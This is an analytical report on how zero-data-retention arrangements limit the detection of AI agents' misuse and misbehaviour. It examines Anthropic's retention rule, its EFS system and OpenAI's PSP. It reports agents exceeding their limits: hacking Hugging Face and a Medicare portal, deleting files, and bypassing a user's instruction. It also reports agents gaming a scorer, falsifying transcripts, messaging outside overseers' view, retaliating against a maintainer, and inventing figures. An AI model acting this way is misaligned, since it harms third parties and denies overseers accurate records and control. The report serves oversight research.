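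A pull request often lacks the information needed to judge the agent's behaviour. During OpenAI's internal trial, the long-running model found a better way to train a small language model for a public contest. Its user had told it to report the results only on the company's Slack. The contest's instructions said to submit them on GitHub, so the model spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions and opened a pull request there.

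Other contestants saw the pull request as a useful contribution. OpenAI soon closed it, but six later record-setting entries cited it. The contestants could not have told from the improvement itself that the model had disobeyed its user. A researcher who counted oversteps by reading pull requests would probably have classed this one as good work. OpenAI could recognise the problem because it had the instruction and the record of what the agent did.

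Misbehaviour aimed at the public is easier to find. Lynch and colleagues describe an agent that proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. When a maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing his decision. The case shows that an agent in real use can retaliate against a person. It can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because the attack became well known and cases where agents accepted a rejection went unnoticed.

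The agent in that case ran on OpenClaw, software that gives agents broad permissions for personal use. But it needed a maintainer's consent to change matplotlib, whereas the bank's agent can write directly to the code that moves payments. The public record therefore contains many attempts that a person could stop, but little evidence of what agents do when nobody has to approve the change.

Published sessions can be more informative, since they may include the user's request and every command the agent ran. But developers choose which sessions to publish, and their choices can bias the apparent rate of bad behaviour. Suppose an agent oversteps in 100 of 10,000 sessions, and developers publish 10% of the ordinary sessions but only 5% of those in which it overstepped, perhaps because they find them embarrassing. The public collection would contain 990 ordinary sessions and 5 in which the agent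 overstepped. The apparent rate would be about 0.5%, half the true rate of 1%. If developers preferred to share dramatic failures, the apparent rate would be too high.

Researchers could reduce this problem by recruiting developers in advance and collecting all their sessions. That would work for open-source projects, where the code is already public. Banks and hospitals could not join on the same terms, because complete sessions would reveal a bank's payments code or a hospital's patient records.

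## Incident reports and who held the records

Some failures become known without anyone sampling ordinary jobs, because a provider, a victim or a customer reports them. Like a doctor's case report on a single patient, these reports can show that something happens, and sometimes why, but not how often. The table compares six incidents by who noticed, who held the records and how long discovery took. The last column covers what would have happened if the AI provider had kept no transcripts, as under ZDR.

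| Incident | Who noticed | Who held the records | Time to discovery | Without the provider's transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Anthropic | Anthropic | Detected in mid-September 2025 | Harder to find and reconstruct |
| Operation against about 50 organisations | Anthropic | Anthropic | Disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 | Single requests might raise an alarm, but linking them would be hard |
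| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI had the transcripts, Hugging Face its own server records | OpenAI made the connection nine days after the break-in | Attack still known, agents' reasons mostly lost |
| Access to an Australian Medicare portal, June 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI had the transcripts, the agency its own server logs | Up to 54 days | Probably not found |
| Agents' posts on a German wiki, 2026 | Outside researchers, and reportedly OpenAI staff before them | The wiki, in its edit history | Staff reportedly knew for weeks before publication | Posts still visible |
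| Deleted files and databases, 2026 | Users | Users | Probably soon after the loss | Loss still obvious |

### Misuse found in a provider's logs

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes suspicious activity that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and recognised as a spying operation only after investigating. The company identified roughly 30 targets and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Under ZDR, it could have reviewed only the past exchanges that its request-level checks had flagged.

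The operation against about 50 organisations depended even more on links between requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes it to Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates. They ran several lines of work in parallel, with a lead agent dividing tasks among many other agents. They saved target lists and stolen passwords so that each session could continue where the last had stopped. Anthropic banned the accounts. A victim could have discovered its own break-in but would have had little chance of learning that the same attacker had other targets.

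Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* uses this operation as an example of what request-level checks can miss under ordinary ZDR. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, from OpenAI, acknowledges the same limit in OpenAI's checks. Anthropic also cites such threats among its reasons for keeping content from Covered Models for 30 days.

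ZDR might not have hidden the whole operation. A session that began by loading a list of targets and stolen passwords might have looked suspicious even from a single request. The agents that received only a small part of the work would have been harder to catch.

Attackers can also hide behind a legitimate customer. In one case, criminals stole a company's API key, the code that identifies its account to Anthropic, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In another, a political activist ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys, switching between them so that his requests blended in with the owners' requests. If a stolen key belongs to a company with ZDR, the thief's requests get the same protection as the company's own. The company might notice an unexpected bill, but it would have no transcript of the thief's requests, because the thief would send them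 from another computer.

The published cases are not a random sample of misuse. Anthropic describes those in its September report as its most notable and novel. It separately analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026. It had found these accounts through automated checks and its own investigations, so the analysis omits misuse that neither method could detect. ZDR makes both methods less effective.

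### The attack on Hugging Face

The next two incidents happened in OpenAI's own tests and training, where ZDR did not apply. They show what investigators can learn from full transcripts and would miss if a ZDR customer's agents did the same thing.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, some of which were impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

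Hugging Face discovered the attack itself. It did not know which model was responsible when it announced the breach on 16 July, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company received a security alert about its own systems on 19 July and connected its agents to the attack the next day. Unnamed sources in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* likewise said that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was over.

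OpenAI had transcripts but was not checking them. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI also had software that monitors models' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. The company says the current version of this software would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident.

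Outsiders could still use the stored transcripts to reconstruct events. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI by two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The three investigators had a copy of the main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

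At first OpenAI gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out that this set was incomplete. OpenAI then searched for every agent that had used the main message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were in the first set. To check the coverage, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. However, parts of many transcripts were missing, so the collection contained only a little over 90% of the activity.

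The transcripts also changed the explanation of the attack. The Decoder had reported in July that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they broke in mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Most already had the answers they needed but wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI still describes the search for solutions online as a main reason for the attack. Hugging Face's server records could show what the agents did, but could hardly have shown why.

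Even these records had gaps. When OpenAI rebuilt the affected system in early July, it erased an earlier message board. Agents had studied how to falsify their own transcripts, and Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts. These were all small experiments and easy to spot. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator access to a cluster that ran it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages but could not rule it out.

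The investigators had too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They caught it making errors and describing the agents' deception too charitably. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

If the bank's agents carried out a similar attack under ZDR, the victim might still notice, but the provider would have no transcripts to give investigators. The bank could supply its own, but an agent with write access might have altered them, and investigators would have no provider copy to compare them with. The bank's transcripts would also lack the model's full reasoning unless the provider had passed it on.

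### The Medicare portal

The second incident was much less visible to its victim. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved data that was not public. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence of access to patients' records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and messages that the government released to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August, at most 54 days after it happened. Twenty-nine days later, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Agency staff read the email the next day and confirmed the weakness on 15 September.

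OpenAI found the incident by reviewing old runs after the Hugging Face attack, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. The review extends to tests from November 2025. It covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents.

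Even without ZDR, an ordinary API customer's transcript could have been deleted before the review began. A log of the Medicare run kept for 30 days would have expired around 19 July, the day before OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face.

Services Australia had its own logs, but apparently had not noticed the intrusion. At the inquiry, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if the company had not sent its email. Once the agency knew what to look for, it used its logs to check whether the agent had done more than OpenAI reported.

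Live monitoring can make old transcripts less important. OpenAI now monitors models during tests, and an alarm sounds if they use the internet in ways they shouldn't. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that this allowed OpenAI to alert New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. A similar check could in principle work under ZDR if the warning signs appeared in a single request. But customers often run their tools on their own machines, where the provider cannot monitor the tools' internet connections.

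Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had searched "hundreds of millions of transcripts" for similar breaches of Australian government websites and found none. That result applies only to the transcripts it searched, which could not have included conversations that Anthropic had never stored.

### Evidence outside the AI companies

Customers can report failures regardless of what their provider stores. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident database, describes how GPT-5.6 Sol deleted users' files and entire working databases without their consent.

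The entry is weak evidence, since the OECD labels its text as AI-generated and bases its assessment on a news article. The reported behaviour is plausible, since the same model had wiped the wrong virtual machines inside OpenAI. To check a customer's report, an outsider would need the agent's instructions, the commands it ran and a backup showing what existed beforehand. A missing database alone does not show that an agent deleted it, or did so without permission.

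A small firm might publish these records to warn others or to get help, but a bank might prefer to say nothing.

Outsiders had better evidence in the case of the German wiki. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by AI agents on DSEwiki, a site for software developers. People had edited the site only about 20 times in the previous decade. The researchers rebuilt deleted pages from its edit history without needing OpenAI's logs, so the posts would have been just as visible if the agents had belonged to a ZDR customer. However, wiki posts do not include the agents' original instructions, so they are poor evidence of how far the agents exceeded them.

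OpenAI confirmed its role only after Reuters reported the incident, according to Fortune (2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees. The public learned about the incident from people who did not depend on OpenAI's records.

### Why a shortage of ZDR cases proves little

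None of the incidents above is known to have come from a ZDR deployment. For such a case to become public, somebody has to notice the failure, have enough evidence to explain it and be willing to publish. Under ZDR, the customer has to do most of this alone.

OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* in September 2026 with six example reports. Any OpenAI employee can flag a case for investigation and possible publication, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. But employees can't find cases in a ZDR customer's ordinary traffic, because they have no transcripts of it.

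In one of the six reports, a model looking for a company's earnings used other people's exposed API keys without permission. When it still could not find the figures, it invented some and attributed them to the source the user had requested. The user could easily have missed this, because the numbers would have looked plausible to anyone reading only the answer.

Suppose agents overstep 1,000 times under ZDR and 1,000 times elsewhere. If 0.1% of the ZDR cases and 2% of the others become public, readers would see about one report from ZDR deployments and 20 from elsewhere. The difference would come entirely from how often people noticed and published the cases. A small number of public ZDR reports therefore cannot show that failures under ZDR are rare.

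The absence of published cases does not show whether agents under ZDR overstep rarely or often. If customers published one failure in 1,000, the chance of seeing no published case would be 99% if agents had overstepped 10 times and 37% if they had overstepped 1,000 times, so the absence would slightly favour the lower number. If customers published only one failure in 10,000, the chances would be 99.9% and 90%, and the absence would be almost no evidence for either number.

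A lack of public reports is better evidence that failures are rare when those failures would harm outsiders. If agents under ZDR often attacked other companies, some victims would probably notice, as Hugging Face did, although they might not be able to identify the agent's owner. If an agent switched off a fraud check inside a bank, the bank might not notice for months and would have little reason to announce it.

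The incidents in OpenAI's own tests cannot fill this gap. OpenAI cautions that its six reports do not reflect how often its models misbehave. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to sell, and they ran with reduced safeguards. OpenAI later found that using ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could reduce models' tendency to break into other systems in this test more than 100-fold.

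According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' investigations. If an agent runs under zero data retention, the customer would have to keep much of that log.

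## Anthropic's 30-day retention rule and its revision

A provider that wants its own record of what customers' agents do can refuse to offer ZDR on its most capable models. Anthropic began doing this on 9 June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards and is generally available, while only approved partners can use Mythos 5. Anthropic required all prompts and responses to be stored for 30 days on every platform that offered either model. Less than three months later, it offered eligible customers a temporary exemption.

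### How the rule worked

The rule affected businesses with ZDR but not people on consumer plans, whose conversations Anthropic already stored. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) warned that the rule overrode zero-retention agreements firms had already negotiated, and that firms could not opt out. The agreements still held for older models, so the bank could keep its payments agent on an older Claude model under ZDR, or move it to Fable 5 and accept storage.

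Customers turned on storage for part of their account, not for a single model. On Anthropic's own API, that part is a workspace, and ZDR is unavailable in any workspace that can access a Covered Model. Requests to older models from the same workspace would apparently lose ZDR too. A careful bank would have given Fable 5 its own workspace and kept ZDR in the others.

| How the customer reaches the model | Where it turns storage on | Who holds the stored content |
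|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own API | Each workspace | Anthropic |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Each workspace | Anthropic |
| Amazon Bedrock | The customer's Amazon settings | Amazon |
| Google Cloud's Agent Platform | The customer's Google settings | Google |
| Microsoft Foundry | Each Azure subscription | Anthropic, as data processor |

Only a small group of approved reviewers could open the stored conversations, for example after automated systems had flagged something. Anthropic recorded every access in a log that the reviewers could not alter. Eligible customers could also manage the encryption keys and receive audit logs of access.

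Anthropic deleted the content automatically after 30 days, with some exceptions. In June, these were content that was part of a safety investigation and content that the law required Anthropic to keep. By July, Anthropic had replaced the first exception with one for content that its automated systems had flagged. This could cover much more content, since software can flag an exchange that nobody investigates. The 24 November version of Anthropic's *Covered Models* refers to safety investigations again and describes 30 days as a minimum.

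According to Forrester, Anthropic also promised not to train new Claude models on the content or use it for any purpose unrelated to safety.

### The argument for storage

Anthropic mainly argued that some misuse is visible only across many requests. Its examples were repeated attempts to get a forbidden prompt through, state-sponsored espionage and data extortion. It also argued that retaining data protects customers. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August risk report describes attackers who used a stolen account or API key against the customer's own systems, data or employees. Anthropic caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time.

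OpenAI agrees that single requests are not enough. Aleah Houze, its head of product policy, described someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Each conversation could look harmless on its own.

This argument supports storing content for some time, but not for 30 days in particular. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that Anthropic asked only for "a meaningful period of time". Suppose monitoring software can detect an attack only by examining five related requests together. An attacker who sends one every eight days never has more than four in a 30-day window. The attack then takes 32 days instead of an afternoon, so storage slows a patient attacker without stopping him. A 90-day window would slow him further, but the provider would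 hold three times as much confidential material.

Storing content can also help a provider spot new jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and reduce false alarms. Forrester lists both among Anthropic's purposes.

Anthropic predicted in its risk report that customers "who have come to expect zero retention" would dislike the rule and that its business could suffer, especially if competitors did not follow. It still called the rule essential, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. In the risk report, Anthropic also counted the retention policy among the benefits of working at the frontier of AI, according to Zvi.

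### Why customers objected

Most of the firms Anthropic consulted accepted the case for monitoring but objected to Anthropic holding the data. When a bank gives another company custody of sensitive data, it has to notify its clients, revise its contracts with them and satisfy internal rules on storage and audits. Other rules restrict who may read the material. Law firms hold privileged documents and drug companies hold safety reports, and both already have staff cleared to read them.

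Several companies described the problem in statements Anthropic published. Snowflake, which stores and analyses data for other businesses, said it promises every customer confidentiality. The payments company Stripe said Anthropic's replacement system would let it use Covered Models while keeping the logs in its own Amazon environment. Wells Fargo also wanted its logs in an environment it managed, under its own keys.

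Coding agents make the problem worse because they send so much data. A commenter in lebovic's Hacker News thread, *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, pointed out that "all traffic" from such an agent is basically a firm's entire codebase. Anthropic would have been storing the bank's payments code as the agent sent each file.

Microsoft, which sells Claude through its own cloud, restricted its employees' use of the model, according to *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026). Mentat's *Zero, with an asterisk* (2026), an anonymous web page and so a weaker source, dates Microsoft's instruction to the day after the launch. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles, declined to run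 its verified tests on Fable 5 because it did not want to expose its private questions. The retention rule, which Anthropic had introduced for safety, thus prevented an independent test of the model. The article adds that attackers can steal any stored content and courts can demand it, as a court did with OpenAI's logs in 2025.

Willing goes further and writes that storing proprietary data violates the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. That is too broad, because the GDPR covers only personal data and lets companies store it under certain conditions. A firm might still find those conditions, or its contracts, too hard to meet.

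It is unclear how many customers the rule drove away. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5 but gives no number. Anthropic consulted more than 100 companies, which Help Net Security calls a self-selected group of large buyers. Zvi mentions that relatively few customers adopted Fable 5, but customers had other reasons to hesitate. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* acknowledges complaints about price, retention, and safeguards that blocked harmless requests. Some customers backed the rule, including the data company Databricks, whose endorsement Anthropic published in June.

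### OpenAI's offer and Anthropic's revision

On 19 August, OpenAI said that approved business customers could have ZDR on its most capable models. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across requests without letting OpenAI's staff read the content. The system was still in tests with early customers, so OpenAI had not yet shown that it would catch as much as Anthropic could with stored logs. But as Anthropic had feared, its competitor had not adopted a similar retention rule, so a bank could now choose a leading model from a provider that did not require storage.

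Bloomberg reported the next day that Anthropic was preparing its own alternative. OpenAI's announcement may have affected the timing but can hardly have prompted the design, since Anthropic had already spent months working on it with banks. Kate Jensen, Anthropic's head of Americas, said the company had put hundreds of hours into this work with customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

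On 1 September Anthropic announced the alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which monitors content in the customer's own cloud storage. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 with ZDR. This temporary offer covered only Fable models, although Willing's headline reports that Anthropic dropped the requirement for Mythos too. Ineligible customers remained under the June rule.

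Anthropic had called storage essential in mid-August. From September it let some customers go without it for about 12 weeks, until it opened a public test version of EFS on 23 November. It may have considered the risk small for a short period, because it could choose firms it knew and thought unlikely to attack anyone. But those firms' credentials could still be stolen, and Anthropic had cited theft of business customers' credentials as one reason for keeping content. If a thief had used the bank's key during those weeks, Anthropic would have had to rely on request-level checks to catch the thief.

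Commercial pressure is another likely explanation. PYMNTS notes that Anthropic earned most of its revenue from businesses and was preparing to sell shares to the public, which it did in November. The terms of the offer fit either explanation, and both could be true.

### The terms in late November 2026

Anthropic extended the rule to each new model of this class. It designated Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as Covered Models on 31 August, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Customers then had up to three options.

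| Arrangement | Models | Who can use it | Where the content is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | All Fable and Mythos models | Any customer with access to the model | With Anthropic or the cloud company, for at least 30 days |
| Temporary ZDR | Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Eligible customers, for internal business applications | Not stored, subject to the exceptions to ZDR |
| EFS, public test version | Fable and Mythos models | Eligible organisations | In the customer's own cloud storage, for 30 days |

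The 30-day requirement therefore still applied under EFS, as Metz notes in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, but Anthropic no longer had to hold the content itself. EFS was not yet available through Microsoft Foundry, according to Help Net Security. A bank that bought Claude there could choose only between default storage and temporary ZDR.

Customers have no right to temporary ZDR, and Anthropic can change or withdraw it, including in response to misuse. Anthropic or the cloud company contacts eligible firms, and others can ask to be considered. Some software vendors may pass the offer on to their own business customers under terms agreed with Anthropic. The offer covers a firm's "internal business applications", which Anthropic does not define. An agent that repairs a bank's payments code probably qualifies, but one that answers the bank's customers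 might not.

### What the stored conversations revealed

Anthropic does not appear to have credited any published detection of misuse to content stored under the June rule. The cases in its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) run from December 2025 to August 2026 and involve Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, none of which the rule covered. One of them, the operation against about 50 organisations, supports the argument for linking requests but does not show that withholding ZDR from Fable 5 helped. It also points to a weakness in the rule, because customers and anyone who stole their keys could still use those older models under ZDR.

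The absence of Fable cases doesn't show that the rule failed either. Fable 5 was on sale for less than three months of that period, and the report is a selection of notable cases. The attacks with stolen keys in the August risk report come closer to supporting the rule. But that report covers events only up to 15 July, 36 days after the rule began, and Anthropic may have caught all of those attacks among customers whose content it would have stored without the rule.

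The most useful figure would be the number of attacks by customers who would otherwise have had ZDR that Anthropic found only by linking requests. Anthropic publishes counts for other kinds of safety check. For the first half of 2026, it listed 12,614 reports of child sexual abuse material found by matching files against known examples. A similar count for cross-request monitoring would not have to reveal anything about a customer.

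Nobody has published a behavioural finding from the stored content either. Before releasing Fable 5.1, Anthropic tested its alignment with behavioural evaluations, analyses of its internal activity, a review of its training data, internal pilot use and reports from outside testers. In the launch announcement, Anthropic doesn't list stored customer conversations among these sources, but it does acknowledge that its automated audit gave less visibility into very long tasks and groups of agents working together. Customers' agents do both kinds of work, so their conversations might have helped.

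The closest thing to a result is Anthropic's report that its newest cybersecurity safeguards wrongly blocked 60% less harmless content than before. Part of the drop came from a policy change that let Fable 5.1 search for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic did not say whether stored conversations contributed to the rest.

The rule may also have revealed less hidden work than its wording suggests, because separate workspaces made it easy for customers to accept storage for some jobs and not others. Suppose firms with ZDR run 1,000 agent jobs, of which 300 draft documents and 700 handle payments or patient records. If they accept storage only for the drafting, researchers gain 300 jobs but still see none of the sensitive ones, and reweighting the drafting jobs can't make up for the missing data.

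### Whether "safety work" includes measuring behaviour

Anthropic says it stores content for "safety work", which in ordinary English includes measuring how often an agent exceeds its instructions. Anthropic's help page on the rule gives only examples of misuse, but in September Anthropic also cited "autonomous misbehavior", including agents that do destructive things on their own. Storage is therefore partly meant for catching models that misbehave. *Covered Models* refers readers to Anthropic's general privacy pages for how it uses the content. Neither the promise nor the examples settle whether a customer who accepted storage to help catch attackers and misbehaving agents also agreed to a study of how often the model misbehaves.

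A replay test on the stored conversations would arguably be allowed, since it is not strictly training. Software could run the test and count the failures without showing anyone the text. Having people read the conversations to check those counts would be harder to justify, because Anthropic's one example of a conversation that a reviewer may open is one that has been flagged, and most conversations in a random sample would not be flagged.

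Deleting conversations after 30 days would also prevent Anthropic from building a permanent test set. It released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, 84 days after Fable 5, so by then it would have deleted most of the conversations from Fable 5's first 54 days. It could still replay the most recent month's conversations, but it would be testing each new model on a different set. To distinguish a change in the model from a change in customers' requests, Anthropic would have to run the old and new models on the same month's sample.

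The temporary ZDR offer also made it possible to compare an agent's behaviour with and without storage. Suppose the bank accepted storage for Fable 5 in June and switched to ZDR in September without changing the model, its instructions or its tools. Anthropic could have measured how often the agent overstepped during the summer, grading each job before its record expired. The bank could then have applied the same grader to its own records from the autumn. If the rate had risen, one possible reason would be that the bank gave the agent more sensitive work once Anthropic stopped storing it. Neither Anthropic nor any of its customers appears to have published such a comparison.

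## Monitoring content that stays in the customer's hands

Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which replaces its retention rule, and OpenAI's counterpart, Private Safety Processing (PSP), look for patterns across requests without letting the provider's staff read the text. How much they add depends on what checking each request separately already catches.

### What one request shows

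A single request can show a great deal, because the bank's program normally resends the job's history with each call. ZDR can even make requests more complete. Anthropic's message threads feature holds a conversation in memory for up to an hour after its last use, so the customer's program doesn't have to keep resending it. Under ZDR, the API rejects some requests that use this feature, and Anthropic tells developers to send the full conversation instead.

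OpenAI gives the example of an agent that keeps acting after its user has told it to stop. If the history is intact, a single request contains both the instruction to stop and the actions that followed, so a check on individual requests could in principle catch this.

Monitoring becomes harder when a program shortens the conversation history. Anthropic lets ZDR customers clear old tool results from a conversation or replace earlier turns with a summary. Suppose the engineer tells the agent in request 3 to leave the fraud checks alone. At request 120, the program replaces the earlier turns with a summary that omits this instruction, and at request 180 the agent switches off a check. The monitoring software examined requests 3 and 180 as they passed, but neither contained both the instruction and the agent's violation of it.

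Dividing a job among several agents has the same effect. A lead agent might give a second agent only the instruction to make a failing test pass. In the second agent's request, the software would find an ordinary instruction and an ordinary edit. The software also can't connect a thief's session on Monday with another on Thursday, or with a third from a different account.

The monitor needs some record of the past to recover these connections. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, says of PSP in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that no system can detect behaviour over time unless it retains something over time. The two companies mainly had to decide who would hold that record.

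### How EFS works

Suppose the bank moves its payments agent to Fable 5.2 and turns on EFS, which has been in public testing since 23 November 2026.

1. The bank sets up storage with Amazon or Google, under its own encryption keys, access rules and audit logs. EFS takes effect only once this set-up is complete.
2. The bank's program sends requests as before. The provider's computers still have to read each one to run the model, and the existing request-level checks still apply.
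3. The system transfers the prompt and response to the bank's storage and promptly deletes the temporary copy, according to Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*. The bank must keep this content for 30 days.
4. Monitoring software scans the stored content for patterns. Jon Turow, Anthropic's head of safeguards for its most advanced models, told Metz that the cloud service would run Anthropic's software in "occasional 15-minute scans". This could mean that each scan lasts 15 minutes or that it covers 15 minutes of traffic.
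5. When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a record called a Safety Case. This lists the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts, but contains no prompts or responses. The bank can collect it from its storage or through an API and feed it into its existing security software.
6. Anthropic gets an alert too, along with monitoring metadata, but cannot open the transcripts.
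7. The bank's security staff review the flagged transcripts and report back to Anthropic. On Anthropic's own platform they have seven calendar days.

Help Net Security reports that on Amazon Bedrock and in the Google-managed version of Claude, the cloud company operates the safeguards and the content never leaves its environment. A bank that uses Claude on Bedrock therefore trusts Amazon to run Anthropic's monitoring software as described.

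When Anthropic announced EFS in September, customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review were separate options. A firm could apparently leave its content in Anthropic's storage and turn off only review by Anthropic's staff. Such a firm would be more useful to researchers than one that takes all three options, because Anthropic would still hold its conversations and could analyse them, at least with software.

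Abdullahi lists code-execution containers, uploaded files, batch results and Managed Agents sessions among the data that EFS excludes. According to Anthropic's documentation, Managed Agents does not run sessions at all under EFS. Anthropic makes an exception for self-hosted Managed Agents under ordinary ZDR, but not under EFS. A firm that wants Anthropic to host its agents must therefore choose another arrangement, and Anthropic will then store those sessions.

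As with ordinary ZDR, Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the API to block other excluded features, so data from a code-execution container could stay with Anthropic, outside the bank's storage. EFS also excludes workspaces in HIPAA mode, so a hospital that relies on Anthropic's HIPAA arrangement cannot add EFS to the same workspace. On Covered Models, a firm that supplies its own encryption key loses structured outputs, a feature that forces answers into a fixed format for other software to read.

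Anthropic may keep flagged exchanges for up to two years, and its documentation does not exempt EFS customers from this rule. That seems to conflict with Anthropic's assurance, reported by Help Net Security, that neither it nor its cloud partners keep copies once the content has reached the customer's storage. Both could be true if the two-year rule applies only to exchanges that a request-level check flags before the transfer, but the bank's lawyers would want that confirmed in writing.

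### Whether customers can read what they store

Press accounts suggest that customers can read the stored conversations, but Anthropic's documentation does not confirm this. Abdullahi reports that the customer's staff review flagged transcripts, which implies that they can read them. Metz reports that customers hold the encryption keys and receive details about the related transcript data. Stripe, in an endorsement that Anthropic published in September, said it expected its own security controls to govern access to the logs and their review.

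Anthropic's documentation, however, calls the stored material "Sealed Safety Data" and does not explain what the seal prevents. "Sealed" may mean only that the customer has encrypted the files, or it may mean that only the monitoring software can open them, perhaps to stop someone inside the firm from altering the evidence. In the second case, the bank's staff would have to use the identifiers in the Safety Case to find the matching conversations in the bank's own logs.

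The first reading fits the published accounts better but is not certain. Whichever reading is right, the bank can keep its own log, since its program assembles every prompt and receives every response. Unless that log records the identifiers that EFS uses, staff would have to match conversations by time and content.

Whether the bank can open the sealed data matters a great deal to researchers. If it can, every EFS customer has a complete and uniform record of its agents' conversations from the last 30 days. If it can't, the only readable records are the logs each firm chose to keep.

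### How PSP works

OpenAI previewed PSP on 19 August 2026 and began rolling it out in September, according to the Russian article *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September but does not appear to have published one by early December. The public description of PSP is therefore less detailed than that of EFS.

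Under ZDR, the content stays on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version in which OpenAI stores the content, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. In both versions, automated systems examine related interactions together. OpenAI's *pacing our model development* adds that these systems discard the data after analysis and keep only narrowly defined signals about any abuse. This implies that OpenAI's software has a readable copy during the analysis, and that the customer's store holds the long-term record.

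When the software finds a problem, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity. OpenAI can use these to decide whether to act against the account, without its staff receiving the content. The customer can investigate in its own systems, and may choose to send OpenAI the relevant text to appeal, explain legitimate work or help investigate abuse.

OpenAI still keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, and it can move a customer to Safety Retention, which lets OpenAI staff read flagged exchanges. PSP may therefore work as a first warning, with the more intrusive Safety Retention available if the warning is serious and the customer does not help.

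The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that PSP covers eligible business and API customers but not people on consumer ChatGPT plans. OpenAI already stores conversations on those plans.

| | EFS (Anthropic) | PSP (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Public test version since 23 November 2026 | Rollout since September 2026 |
| Where the content is | Customer's Amazon or Google storage | Customer's infrastructure; storage at OpenAI in development |
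| Who holds the keys | Customer | Customer |
| How long the customer keeps content | 30 days | Not published |
| Who runs the monitoring | Anthropic or the cloud company | OpenAI |
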